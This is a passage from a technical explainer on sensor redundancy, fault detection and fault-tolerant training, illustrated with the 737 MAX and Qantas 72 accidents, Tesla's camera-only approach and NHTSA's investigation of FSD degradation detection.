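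The calculation also assumes that somebody notices and repairs a failed sensor within the hour. If nobody does for 100 hours, each sensor has nearly a 10% chance of failing in that time, and the chance that at least two fail is about 2.5%. That averages 25 in 100,000 per hour, five times the contribution of the shared cause. A system that outvotes a bad sensor therefore also needs to report it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) notes that the A330's flight control computers could reject a unit's data for the rest of a flight without warning the pilots.

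A common cause of failure can lie outside the sensors. During its review, the FAA found that two sets of wires for the 737 MAX's stabiliser ran so close together that one short circuit could have affected both. Boeing had to reroute wires in 12 areas of the aircraft. Airbus put the A330's flight control computers in separate locations and used different hardware and software for the primary and secondary ones. It also had different teams write the software for the two channels inside each computer.

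The 5% is only an illustration. Shared failures are rare, and each tends to have its own cause, so manufacturers seldom have enough data to measure the fraction for a particular set of sensors.

### Ways to combine readings

With two readings, software can subtract one from the other and react if the difference stays above a threshold for a set time. This *comparison* detects a fault but does not identify the faulty sensor. The software can then switch the function off, alert a person or use the more cautious reading, such as the shorter distance to an obstacle, which causes some needless braking. The threshold cannot be very small, because healthy sensors in different places measure slightly different things.

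With three readings, software can take a *vote*, which works best for yes-or-no questions such as whether a drone has landed. For continuous quantities, engineers more often use *middle-value selection*, which discards the highest and lowest readings. If three vanes read 2.3, 2.4 and 50.6 degrees, the average is 18.4 degrees but the middle value is 2.4.

If only one of three sensors is wrong, the middle value always lies between the two correct readings or equals one of them, however large the error is. With ordinary random noise, taking the middle value is slightly less precise than averaging. It reduces the typical error to 67% of a single sensor's, compared with 58% for averaging. But if two sensors are wrong in the same direction, the middle value is wrong too.

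*Weighted fusion* combines sensors of unequal precision. If sensor A reads a with a typical error σₐ, and sensor B reads b with a typical error σ_b, the most precise combination of the two, assuming independent errors that average zero, is

fused value = (a/σₐ² + b/σ_b²) / (1/σₐ² + 1/σ_b²)

Kalman filters use the same principle. If a lidar has a typical error of 0.1 metres and a camera has a typical error of 2 metres, their weights are 100 and 0.25, so the lidar determines 99.75% of the result. That is sensible while both sensors work. But if a van is 30 metres ahead and a faulty lidar puts it at 40, the fused distance is 39.98 metres, even though the camera correctly reads 30.

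The formula also gives an uncertainty for the fused value, about 0.1 metres here. This depends only on the assumed errors, so it is the same whether or not the readings agree. A disagreement of 10 metres is five times what those errors would normally produce, so comparing the readings before fusing them would catch it. Without such a comparison, weighted fusion reduces noise but offers little protection against faults.

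### The Boeing 737 MAX: two vanes, one in use

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of its nose. Its engines are larger than those of the previous model and sit higher and further forward. According to the FAA, this made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing added a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. It followed fixed rules, with no learned component.

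Each of the two flight control computers read the vane on its own side, and the active computer alternated from one flight to the next. On any given flight, MCAS therefore acted on readings from one vane, and readings from the other vane could not stop it.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. The Indonesian accident report, quoted by the FAA, found that a repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) states that the recorded angle of attack became erroneous shortly after takeoff. The left sensor's reading reached 74.5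 degrees while the right one's was 15.3, according to a summary by the Flight Safety Foundation (2019).

Once the Lion Air crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots countered with the electric trim switches, which also reset MCAS, so it could act again five seconds later. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the nose-down limit. Near the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force (about 460 newtons) and could not hold altitude. Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the evening before. They switched off the electric trim after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and landed safely.

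Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", a category below "hazardous", because it expected pilots to respond within seconds. That rating did not require a fault tree, a diagram of all the failures that could lead to the event. A fault tree would have made the dependence on one vane obvious. Boeing tested the event in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly rather than injecting a false vane reading, so the pilots never faced the stall warning and the conflicting airspeeds and altitudes that a false reading would also have caused.

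Investigators still disagree about the crew's role in the Ethiopian crash. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of how the pilots performed before MCAS activated.

Comparing the two vanes' readings would probably have prevented both accident sequences. The aircraft had an alert for vanes that differed by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge and did not affect MCAS. The redesigned software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. In the two accidents, they differed by about 21 and 59 degrees.

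If the vanes agree closely enough, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous output. Suppose the true angle is 3 degrees and the left vane jumps to 8. The middle of 8, 3 and the previous 3 is still 3, whereas the average of the two vanes would be 5.5. If the true angle then rises to 6, the vanes read 11 and 6, and the output becomes 6. When the angle returns to 3, the vanes read 8 and 3, but the output stays at 6 because 6 lies between them. The rule suppresses brief disturbances well, but a lasting error of up to 5.5 degrees can still affect the output. The previous output can't replace a third vane because it came from the same two vanes.

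If the aircraft detects that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps working with only the other. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Boeing also limited the effect of a false reading, which protects the aircraft even if a fault gets past every check on the vanes. MCAS can now activate only once for each period of high angle of attack, and a limit on its total movement lets the pilots hold level flight with the column alone.

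The European regulator, EASA, originally wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data. Informa Markets reports that EASA let the aircraft return to service in January 2021 after Boeing committed to a "synthetic" sensor, which would derive the angle from other data. EASA later accepted two vanes with better monitoring and a manual switch for selecting the air data source. According to FlightGlobal, EASA acknowledged that no formal rule required a third sensor and that the aircraft might lose some of its speed-trim function. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a third sensor mainly keeps a function available.

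According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), the new monitoring software blocks a vane's data or replaces them with a default value if the vane fails to produce the expected result in any of five situations. An alert then shows whether the left or right vane is at fault, which comparing two readings cannot reveal by itself.

### Qantas flight 72: three vanes and a remembered value

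On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending short spikes of false values. Two minutes later, the nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. The flight control software followed rules engineers had specified and had no learned component.

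For most quantities, the flight control computers used the middle of the three units' values. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the vanes are. Vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way, and the middle value would then be one of the wrong ones. The software instead averaged vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and added several protections:

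1. It checked all three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, the software rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If vane 1 or vane 2 differed from the middle value by more than a threshold, the software immediately stopped using the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, it took the average of vanes 1 and 2 once, without comparing them with vane 3.
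4. After that it went back to normal operation, in which a rate limit let the value change only gradually.

These rules worked for a single spike, a sudden lasting error and a steady drift. They failed if a short spike started the 1.2-second hold and another spike was present when the hold ended. Investigators used simulations to work out a sequence that matches the first pitch-down.

| Time after the start of the first spike | Vane 1 value | Vane 2 value | Value the computers used |
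| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| Until about 1.6 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would mean a deep stall, so two protective functions moved the elevators nose-down, one by 4 degrees and the other by 6. The rate limit, meant to keep out sudden errors, then made matters worse by keeping the false value from falling quickly. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

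The spare computers did not help either. After the first pitch-down, the first computer's self-checks removed it from elevator control, and other computers took over. Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, this time with the second computer in charge and running the same algorithm on the same false data. Airbus's separate software teams had worked from one specification, so their programs shared its flaw.

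The flaw came from an attempt to deal with a common cause. During a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the algorithm rejected the correct reading from vane 1 because vanes 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong together. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and introduced the 1.2-second hold. In its safety assessment, Airbus identified only one way for a false angle to push the nose down, a simultaneous error in two units, and put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It did not consider repeated spikes from a single unit, partly because the unit's manufacturer had not listed them as a possible fault. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the value of another, but could not establish what triggered this.

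This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and the closely related A340s. That rate is about 36 times the assessed limit, though a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. Airbus had at least restricted the protective functions near the ground. Below 500 feet, one function acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds, which was longer than a spike could last before the software rejected the unit. The other was inactive at normal approach speeds.

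Airbus kept the average of vanes 1 and 2 but removed the hold, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's safety notice (2011). The new software also checks each value for oscillation and, if it finds any, rejects the unit for the rest of the flight. Middle-value selection would have ignored both spikes on flight 72, but it would have brought back the problem with the two right-hand vanes. The choice of rule depends on which faults the engineers expect. A replacement rule needs the same fault-injection tests as the old one, including repeated faults at intervals that might defeat it.

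### When a network combines the readings

Investigators could identify the step in the A330's software that let the second spike through. Many cars now use a neural network to combine camera, lidar and radar data, and the network has no such step to find. Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error on the training examples. If the lidar worked in nearly all of them, the network can get most of its distance information from the lidar, and training does little to improve its distance estimates from images. The result can resemble the weighted average above with nearly all the weight on one sensor, except that no engineer chose the weights and they may change with the scene.

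Suppose the lidar now places a van at 40 metres while the image shows it at 30. A comparison rule would flag the difference, but the network has no such rule unless it learned one in training, and contradictory readings are rare in data from well-maintained cars. The network may place the van at 40 metres, report two vans, or give the van a confidence score so low that later software discards it. Losing all lidar data can mislead the network just as much. If the software fills the gap with an empty point cloud, the network receives much the same input as it would on an open road.

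Developers can train a network with some of its inputs missing, but a corrupted input is harder to recognise than an absent one. They can also run a separate detector for each sensor and compare the object lists in ordinary code. This reveals disagreements, but it takes more computing power and gives each detector less information. Even with separate networks, Baidu's Apollo had trouble with a misaligned lidar in nearly every scenario that Tian and colleagues tested.

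### Cameras alone or with lidar and radar

According to *Tesla Bet On 'Pure Vision' For Self-Driving* (Nedelea, 2024), Elon Musk argues for Tesla's camera-only cars on the basis that people drive using vision and intelligence, so cars should be able to as well. Road signs, signals and lane markings are made for eyes. Tesla also argues that adding other kinds of sensor causes confusion, because if the radar or lidar contradicts the cameras, the software has to decide which is right and may decide wrongly.

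Extra sensors can indeed cause problems. Radar produces ghost targets, and a car that brakes for them may be hit from behind. Software that accepts only objects confirmed by both camera and lidar can discard a real pedestrian. Apollo's trouble with a misaligned lidar could not have occurred in a car without lidar. In simulations by Matos and colleagues, a noisy gyroscope did more harm than a missing one.

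Waymo calls its combination of cameras, lidar and radar indispensable, and mixing sensor types does make it less likely that a single cause will disable them all. Lidar does not need daylight, and radar works through fog. Tesla's cars have several cameras with overlapping views, so the car can still see if one lens is smeared, but dense fog affects all the cameras at once. Nedelea adds that cameras do not perceive depth as human eyes do and calls radar or lidar an extra safety net, but concedes that weather affects these sensors too.

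Human drivers show that vision can be sufficient for driving, but they also crash in fog and low sun, and a driverless taxi service presumably aims to do better. Removing a sensor to avoid conflicting readings doesn't correct errors in the sensors that remain. MCAS used only one vane, so it had no conflicting readings to resolve when that vane was wrong. Disagreement between sensors is useful if the software responds sensibly, for instance by slowing the vehicle, but dangerous if the software simply averages the readings or follows the wrong sensor.

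Waymo's and Tesla's operating records do not settle whether self-driving cars need radar or lidar. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel, which is good evidence that its whole system works. Most of Tesla's driving has a supervising driver who can prevent crashes, so the two records measure different things. The companies also differ in their software, maps, onboard checks on planned paths and operating areas. Since October 2024, US regulators have been investigating crashes involving Tesla's system in poor visibility, but the crashes alone cannot show whether radar or lidar would have prevented them.

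A comparison in which only the sensors differ is still missing. One developer would have to train the same system with and without lidar and radar, then drive both versions through the same fog, glare and injected faults. Tesla may already have part of the data. Nedelea notes that older Teslas had radar and that the company later disabled it through software. Crash rates before and after that change would be informative if Tesla could separate the effect of disabling radar from the effects of other changes in the same updates.

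Until such results exist, the case for using several kinds of sensor is strongest for cars without a driver. In a supervised car, the driver is a backup who provides judgement that a second camera can't, but the driver's eyes fail in the same fog and low sun as the cameras.

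## Detecting a degraded sensor in time

A backup sensor or a supervising driver can take over only if the vehicle detects that the original sensor's data are no longer good enough, a task called *degradation detection*. Engineers can test the sensor's electronics, compare its readings with predictions, check camera images for dirt and glare, or use scores from a trained network. Each method misses some faults, and reducing false alarms usually delays the detection of real faults.

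### Tests built into the sensor

The simplest tests check the sensor's electronics and the format of its data. A sensor can monitor its own voltage and temperature, and it can feed a known signal through its circuits and check the result. Its messages can carry a counter and a *checksum*, a number computed from the contents. The receiving computer repeats the computation, and if the result differs, the message changed on the way. The computer can also reject impossible values, such as a jump of 50 metres per second in an airliner's speed within a tenth of a second.

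A frozen camera can pass these tests if its electronics attach a new counter value to an old image. Comparing the images themselves works better, because random noise in the image sensor makes successive images differ slightly even when nothing in the scene moves, such as at a red light. Two identical images are therefore almost certainly copies. The comparison has to come before any compression that smooths out the noise.

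Built-in tests are fast and cause few false alarms. However, they mostly miss problems outside the electronics, such as mud on a lens.

### Comparing readings with predictions

A *residual* is the difference between a sensor's reading and the value that a model or another sensor predicts. Its size means little by itself, because healthy sensors and good predictions also have errors. A residual of half a metre would be suspicious for a precise lidar but ordinary for a satellite receiver. The standard test therefore divides the square of the residual, r, by its expected variance, S, and raises an alarm if

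r²/S > threshold

When a sensor directly measures a quantity that a Kalman filter estimates, the variance of the difference between the measurement and the filter's prediction is S = P + R, where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise.

Suppose a car receives a satellite position once a second and uses wheel speed and inertial readings to predict its position in between. The typical error is 0.4 metres for the prediction and 0.3 metres for the satellite position, so the difference between them, r, has a variance of S = 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. If the errors follow a bell curve, r²/S exceeds 10.8 in only 0.1% of checks on healthy sensors. With that threshold, a satellite position 2 metres from the prediction triggers an alarm, because 2²/0.25 = 16. A position 1 metre away gives 4 and passes.

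The filter then uses the accepted reading to correct its estimate, which makes slow drift hard to detect. In this example, it moves the estimate by P/S = 64% of the residual. Now suppose a spoofer shifts the satellite position sideways by 0.1 metres every second. The estimate follows the false position, and the residual stops growing once each correction equals the new drift:

0.64r = 0.1

This gives r ≈ 0.16 metres and r²/S ≈ 0.1, about a hundredth of the threshold. After a minute, the estimated position is wrong by nearly 6 metres, but r²/S in a typical check has stayed far below the threshold. The drift alone would trigger an alarm only if it exceeded about 1 metre per second.

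Averaging the residuals helps because it cancels out random errors but not drift. But with these numbers, the average takes about 110 seconds to stand out clearly from the noise, and by then the position is off by 11 metres.

A better prediction helps more, but the car needs a more accurate inertial unit to make it. If the prediction's typical error is 0.1 metres instead of 0.4, the filter moves its estimate by only 10% of each residual. The same drift then produces a residual of up to 1 metre and an r²/S of about 10, so random noise usually pushes that ratio over the threshold within 20 seconds, by which time the estimate is only about a metre off.

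Engineers can also keep a second estimate of position that never uses the suspect sensor, for example by matching lidar data to a map. The gap between this estimate and the satellite position grows at the full 0.1 metres per second, because the estimate does not follow the drift.

The test also depends on a realistic value for S. If engineers set S too low, healthy sensors trigger false alarms, but raising it to stop those alarms makes the test miss more faults.

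The test compares two sources, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. If the wheels spin on ice, the predicted position is wrong, and the test may reject a correct satellite reading. Similarly, Possenti and colleagues write that sensor fusion can compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying it. They cite a method by Jin and colleagues that diagnoses camera and lidar faults, partly through *analytical redundancy*, which means calculating the same quantity in more than one way. That method uses the radar as a fault-free reference, so a misaligned radar could cause a wrong diagnosis.

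### Finding dirt and glare in the image

A camera monitor checks the image for signs of trouble. Mud on the lens leaves a fixed patch, which is a useful clue only when the vehicle is moving. In a parked car, software can easily mistake a covered lens for a dark garage.

Most recent monitors use machine learning, and their developers lack real examples to train them on. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes scarce data as a common obstacle in research on dirty lenses and bad weather. It credits Valeo, a car-parts supplier, with leading the work on detecting blocked lenses and with WoodScape, the first published dataset of soiled-camera images.

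Many developers therefore add artificial dirt to clean images. *Occluded nuScenes* divides each image into a 10 × 10 grid and places random patches in the cells. It makes the patches stronger in bright areas, where real dirt is more visible, and uses three levels of severity to imitate a gradual build-up. A monitor trained on such images may still recognise the artificial patches better than real dirt.

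Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, describes a monitor that works from a single image. A neural network estimates the severity, from 0 to 1, of 12 problems, including fog, glare, blur and a blocked lens. A formula then combines the severities, s, into a health index:

H = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

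An index of 1 means a healthy image. The weights, w, reflect how dangerous Aher considers each problem. A blocked lens has a weight of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 lowers the index to 0.7^1.84 ≈ 0.52, which counts as "critical". Vignetting, a darkening towards the corners, has a weight of 0.77, so the same severity lowers the index only to 0.76, which counts as "degraded". A plain average of the 12 severities would be 0.025 in both cases and would hide the blocked lens.

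Aher trained the network on street images with artificial faults, because the exact severity of each fault is known. On such images, the index was wrong by 0.064 on average. Aher counted an index below 0.8 as a warning. For the seven faults that made YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, fail, the warning came at a severity 0.47 units lower than the failure on average, with a spread of 0.25. The monitor also responded to real images of fog, rain and snow without further training.

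This lead is measured in severity, so the warning time depends on how fast conditions change. If fog thickens steadily from none to the maximum over a minute, a lead of 0.47 units gives 28 seconds of warning. If the car drives into a fog bank in two seconds, the same lead gives less than one second, and a sudden splash of mud may allow no warning.

The formula also accounts for much of the lead. With accurate severity estimates, the index falls below 0.8 once a blocked lens reaches severity 0.11 or fog reaches 0.16. This cautious threshold gives early warnings but also flags many images the detector can still handle. Aher presents the index's bands as adjustable for each vehicle, not as universal safety limits.

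The monitor also maps the unreliable parts of the image and can assign a low reliability to any object detected there. This helps with a blurred pedestrian, but not with one completely hidden by mud, because the detector finds no object for the monitor to assess.

### Why a network's own confidence is weak evidence

Low confidence scores from a perception network are an unreliable sign of a bad sensor, although using them would need no extra network. A score of 0.9 for a car reflects how strongly part of the image resembles the cars in the training data, not whether the lens is clean. An object that the network misses gets no score at all.

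Average confidence can even rise when the image gets worse. Suppose a network detects five cars on a clear day with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55, which average 0.74. If fog then hides the three most distant cars, which have the lowest scores, and the other two scores don't change, the average rises to 0.93. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a badly degraded image produces few or no detections, often with high confidence that nothing is there.

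Developers can *calibrate* the scores so that, for example, 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. This makes the scores more accurate but doesn't recover objects the detector missed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies that illustrate the difference. Kuzucu and colleagues improved a detector's calibration on foggy street scenes, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one driving dataset and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Both teams set their score thresholds using data like the training data, so neither could guarantee a particular miss rate when conditions changed.

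Another approach is to run several networks on the same image and check whether they agree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested this in a driving simulator. On a rainy night, the networks disagreed strongly. Their confidence also rose at first, then dropped and later recovered, so high confidence at one moment did not mean it would stay high. Disagreement is a useful warning, but running several networks takes more computing power, and networks with similar training data can all make the same mistake.

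*Novelty scores* measure how much an input differs from the training data. Becker and colleagues explain that these scores often respond to the content of the scene instead of the quality of the image. A sensor monitor that relies on them might therefore raise an alarm for a sharp picture of a carnival parade but not for a blurred picture of an ordinary street.

To avoid this, they attached a small additional network to an object detector and trained it to recognise image damage whatever the image shows. The training uses pairs of different pictures with the same artificial damage. The network learns to give both pictures in a pair similar numerical descriptions, and to give differently damaged pictures different ones. In operation, the monitor measures how far an image's description is from the average for clean images.

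In their tests, this distance separated clean images from damaged ones well, with several detectors and on datasets outside the training data. These results are for whole images and don't show whether a detector will miss a particular pedestrian, nor does the team claim they do. The alarm threshold comes from clean images and a chosen false-alarm rate, and may need adjusting for a new camera.

### False alarms and lost time

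Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when a detector runs many times a second. With 100 checks a second, a rate of 0.1% per check gives one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers therefore usually require several alarms in a row before the vehicle reacts.

If false alarms were independent of each other, requiring three in a row before issuing a warning would be enough. The probability of three consecutive false alarms would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which at 100 checks a second means one false warning in about 116 days of continuous driving. The delay would be only 0.03 seconds.

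In practice, a shadow or a patch of wet road can affect many checks in a row. Suppose 0.1% of checks still give a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The table shows how much longer the detector then has to wait.

| Alarms required in a row | Time needed | Average time between false warnings if alarms are independent | Average time if alarms cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
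| 1 | 0.01 s | 10 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 3 | 0.03 s | 116 days | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 0.45 s | Practically never | 3 hours |
| 110 | 1.1 s | Practically never | 112 days |

Requiring so many alarms in a row makes a detector more likely to miss real faults. If it recognises a fault in 95% of checks, independently each time, the chance of 110 alarms in a row is 0.95¹¹⁰, or about 0.4%. A rule such as "90 of the last 110 checks" works much better. But short faults can still get through, as on Qantas flight 72, where the false spikes ended too soon to meet the A330's one-second condition for rejecting the faulty unit.

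The time a detector takes to confirm a fault matters more at high speed. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a car travels 30 metres if confirmation takes 1 second. If the driver then needs 2.5 seconds to respond, the car travels another 75 metres, for a total of 105 metres before braking starts. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes a further 64 metres. If a stationary vehicle is 100 metres ahead when dust blinds the cameras, the car hits it before the driver brakes.

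A detector that needs half a second would shorten the total distance by 15 metres. Halving the speed with the original detector would shorten it from 169 to about 69 metres.

Frequent false warnings also make drivers less likely to respond. Suppose dangerous degradation happens once in 1,000 hours of driving and a false warning once every three hours. The driver then gets more than 300 false warnings for each real one and will probably learn to ignore them. A manufacturer can raise the alarm threshold or make the warning less intrusive, but either change can make the driver less likely to react to a real fault.

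### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

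On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage that could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) puts the number of vehicles under investigation at 3,203,754 and lists six more recent incidents for analysis.

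The agency also made the alleged defect more specific. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, but by 2026 it was describing a failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to recognise that the cameras' view had deteriorated and to warn the driver. Tesla developed this system when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which the system detected no problem or warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD relies on neural networks to interpret camera images, and NHTSA's later questions about training data suggest that the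 degradation detector is at least partly learned too.

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and it had concerns about both the original detector and the updated one.

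In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the software uses the image sensor's raw measurements instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from pixels that the sun has saturated. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its test results and its assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

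The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting in some periods. The crashes are good evidence that the detector can miss ordinary conditions, but they can't be used to calculate how often it fails. Crashes prevented by a timely warning are not counted, and nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog or glare.

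NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and then to alert the driver, and what confidence threshold triggers the alert. It also asks for the numbers of false alarms and missed cases, and for any trade-offs Tesla observed when it reduced false detections and unnecessary braking. The answers would show how Tesla balanced false alarms against delay.

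In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA is asking why. The agency thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities, or that they had to intervene. It also asks whether Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate. Musk posted it in reply to a claim that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

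Low sun can also weaken the check on the driver, because the glare that impairs the outside cameras gives drivers a good reason to wear sunglasses. Digital Trends (2026) notes that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, the cabin camera's monitoring does not activate when the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. NHTSA's documents do not suggest that this happened in any of the nine crashes.

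The agency has also requested all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the crashes, driver alerts and false alarms. As of 5 December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Outsiders may struggle to check the reasoning behind any decision it reaches. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents then on the agency's investigation page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

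## Training learned components to tolerate faults

A degradation detector can miss a fault or report it too late, and the perception network then has to work with bad data. Developers can prepare the network for this by training it on faulty data. They can also make it give less weight to damaged input, supply it with stored information about the road, or limit how strongly a controller reacts to small changes in its input. Each method works only if the inputs still contain enough useful information. For instance, a network that processes one image at a time cannot learn to recognise a frozen camera, because a frozen image looks like any normal image of the road.

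### Training on perturbed data

The simplest method is to damage copies of the training images but keep the correct answers. If the correct steering command for a clear image is 5 degrees to the left, the network is trained to give the same command when artificial mud covers part of that image. Over many examples, the network learns to rely on features that survive the damage, such as the overall shape of the road.

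Lambertenghi and colleagues did this with the steering network from their road tests. For every training image, they made one copy altered by a randomly chosen camera perturbation at a random severity. They added the copies to the originals, which roughly doubled the training set, and fine-tuned the network on the result. They kept the clean images to preserve the network's performance in good conditions.

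They then tested both versions in real bad conditions on the full 450-metre street. Each version drove three times in each condition.

| Condition | Runs completed, original network | Runs completed, fine-tuned network | Average distance from normal path, original and fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.18 m and 1.02 m |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.84 m and 1.21 m |
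| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.78 m and 1.34 m |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.08 m and 1.12 m |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.74 m and 1.47 m |

The team also planned to test heavy cloud but gives no results for it.

In bad conditions, the original network completed 1 run out of 12 and the fine-tuned one completed all 12. In glare, the original network crashed in every run, twice within the first 14% of the route. Fine-tuning made the steering steadier in every condition except mud. In mud, the original network steered more smoothly but still failed every run, so smooth steering does not prove that a network is driving well.

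The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for any single condition is weaker. If two networks were equally good and three of their six runs failed, all three failures would fall on the original network one time in 20. Three passes in three runs are also compatible with a failure probability as high as 63%.

The team compared the fine-tuned network only with the original, not with one given the same amount of extra training on clean images. Extra training might explain the small improvement in normal conditions, but it seems unlikely to explain the large one in mud and glare. The training images came from the street used for the tests, but the team recorded them in autumn and ran the tests in winter, with different cars parked along the road.

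### Removing whole sensors during training

A network that combines camera and lidar data often relies too heavily on the lidar. *Sensor dropout* counters this by blanking one sensor's entire input in some training examples, so the network has to use the other sensor's data. The network can then learn that an empty point cloud does not always mean an empty road, because some examples pair an empty cloud with an image of a van.

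*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) gives a recipe for an object detector with three training phases:

1. Train the camera branch without lidar, so that it can detect objects alone.
2. Freeze the camera and lidar branches and train the part that combines them. Half of the examples contain both sensors' data, a quarter lack the lidar and a quarter lack the camera.
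3. Train all the parts together in the same proportions, but with smaller adjustments.

Another detector, *MambaFusion* (2026), was trained with a dropout probability of 15%. It kept 87.9% of its overall detection score when it lost all its cameras and 79.7% when it lost its lidar. Without lidar, a stricter measure of detection accuracy fell to 67.3% of its normal value. These scores average over many objects and don't show whether the missed ones were distant parked cars or nearby pedestrians, so they aren't enough to support the paper's claim that the detector preserves essential safety margins.

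*MAMMOTH* (2026) describes an off-road driving network that uses a colour camera, a thermal camera and a three-dimensional point cloud. In driving tests, the network generalised well to the loss of one sensor type, particularly at night. However, its collision rate was high without the point cloud, and also rose sharply when only the colour camera was left.

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) describes a method that removes the sensor the network currently depends on most, whereas random dropout may remove one it barely uses. The method estimates this dependence from the network's attention weights, which set how much each input contributes. The experiments used a real robot arm that lost its vision during a task. According to the paper, researchers have rarely tested such losses on real robots in a closed loop.

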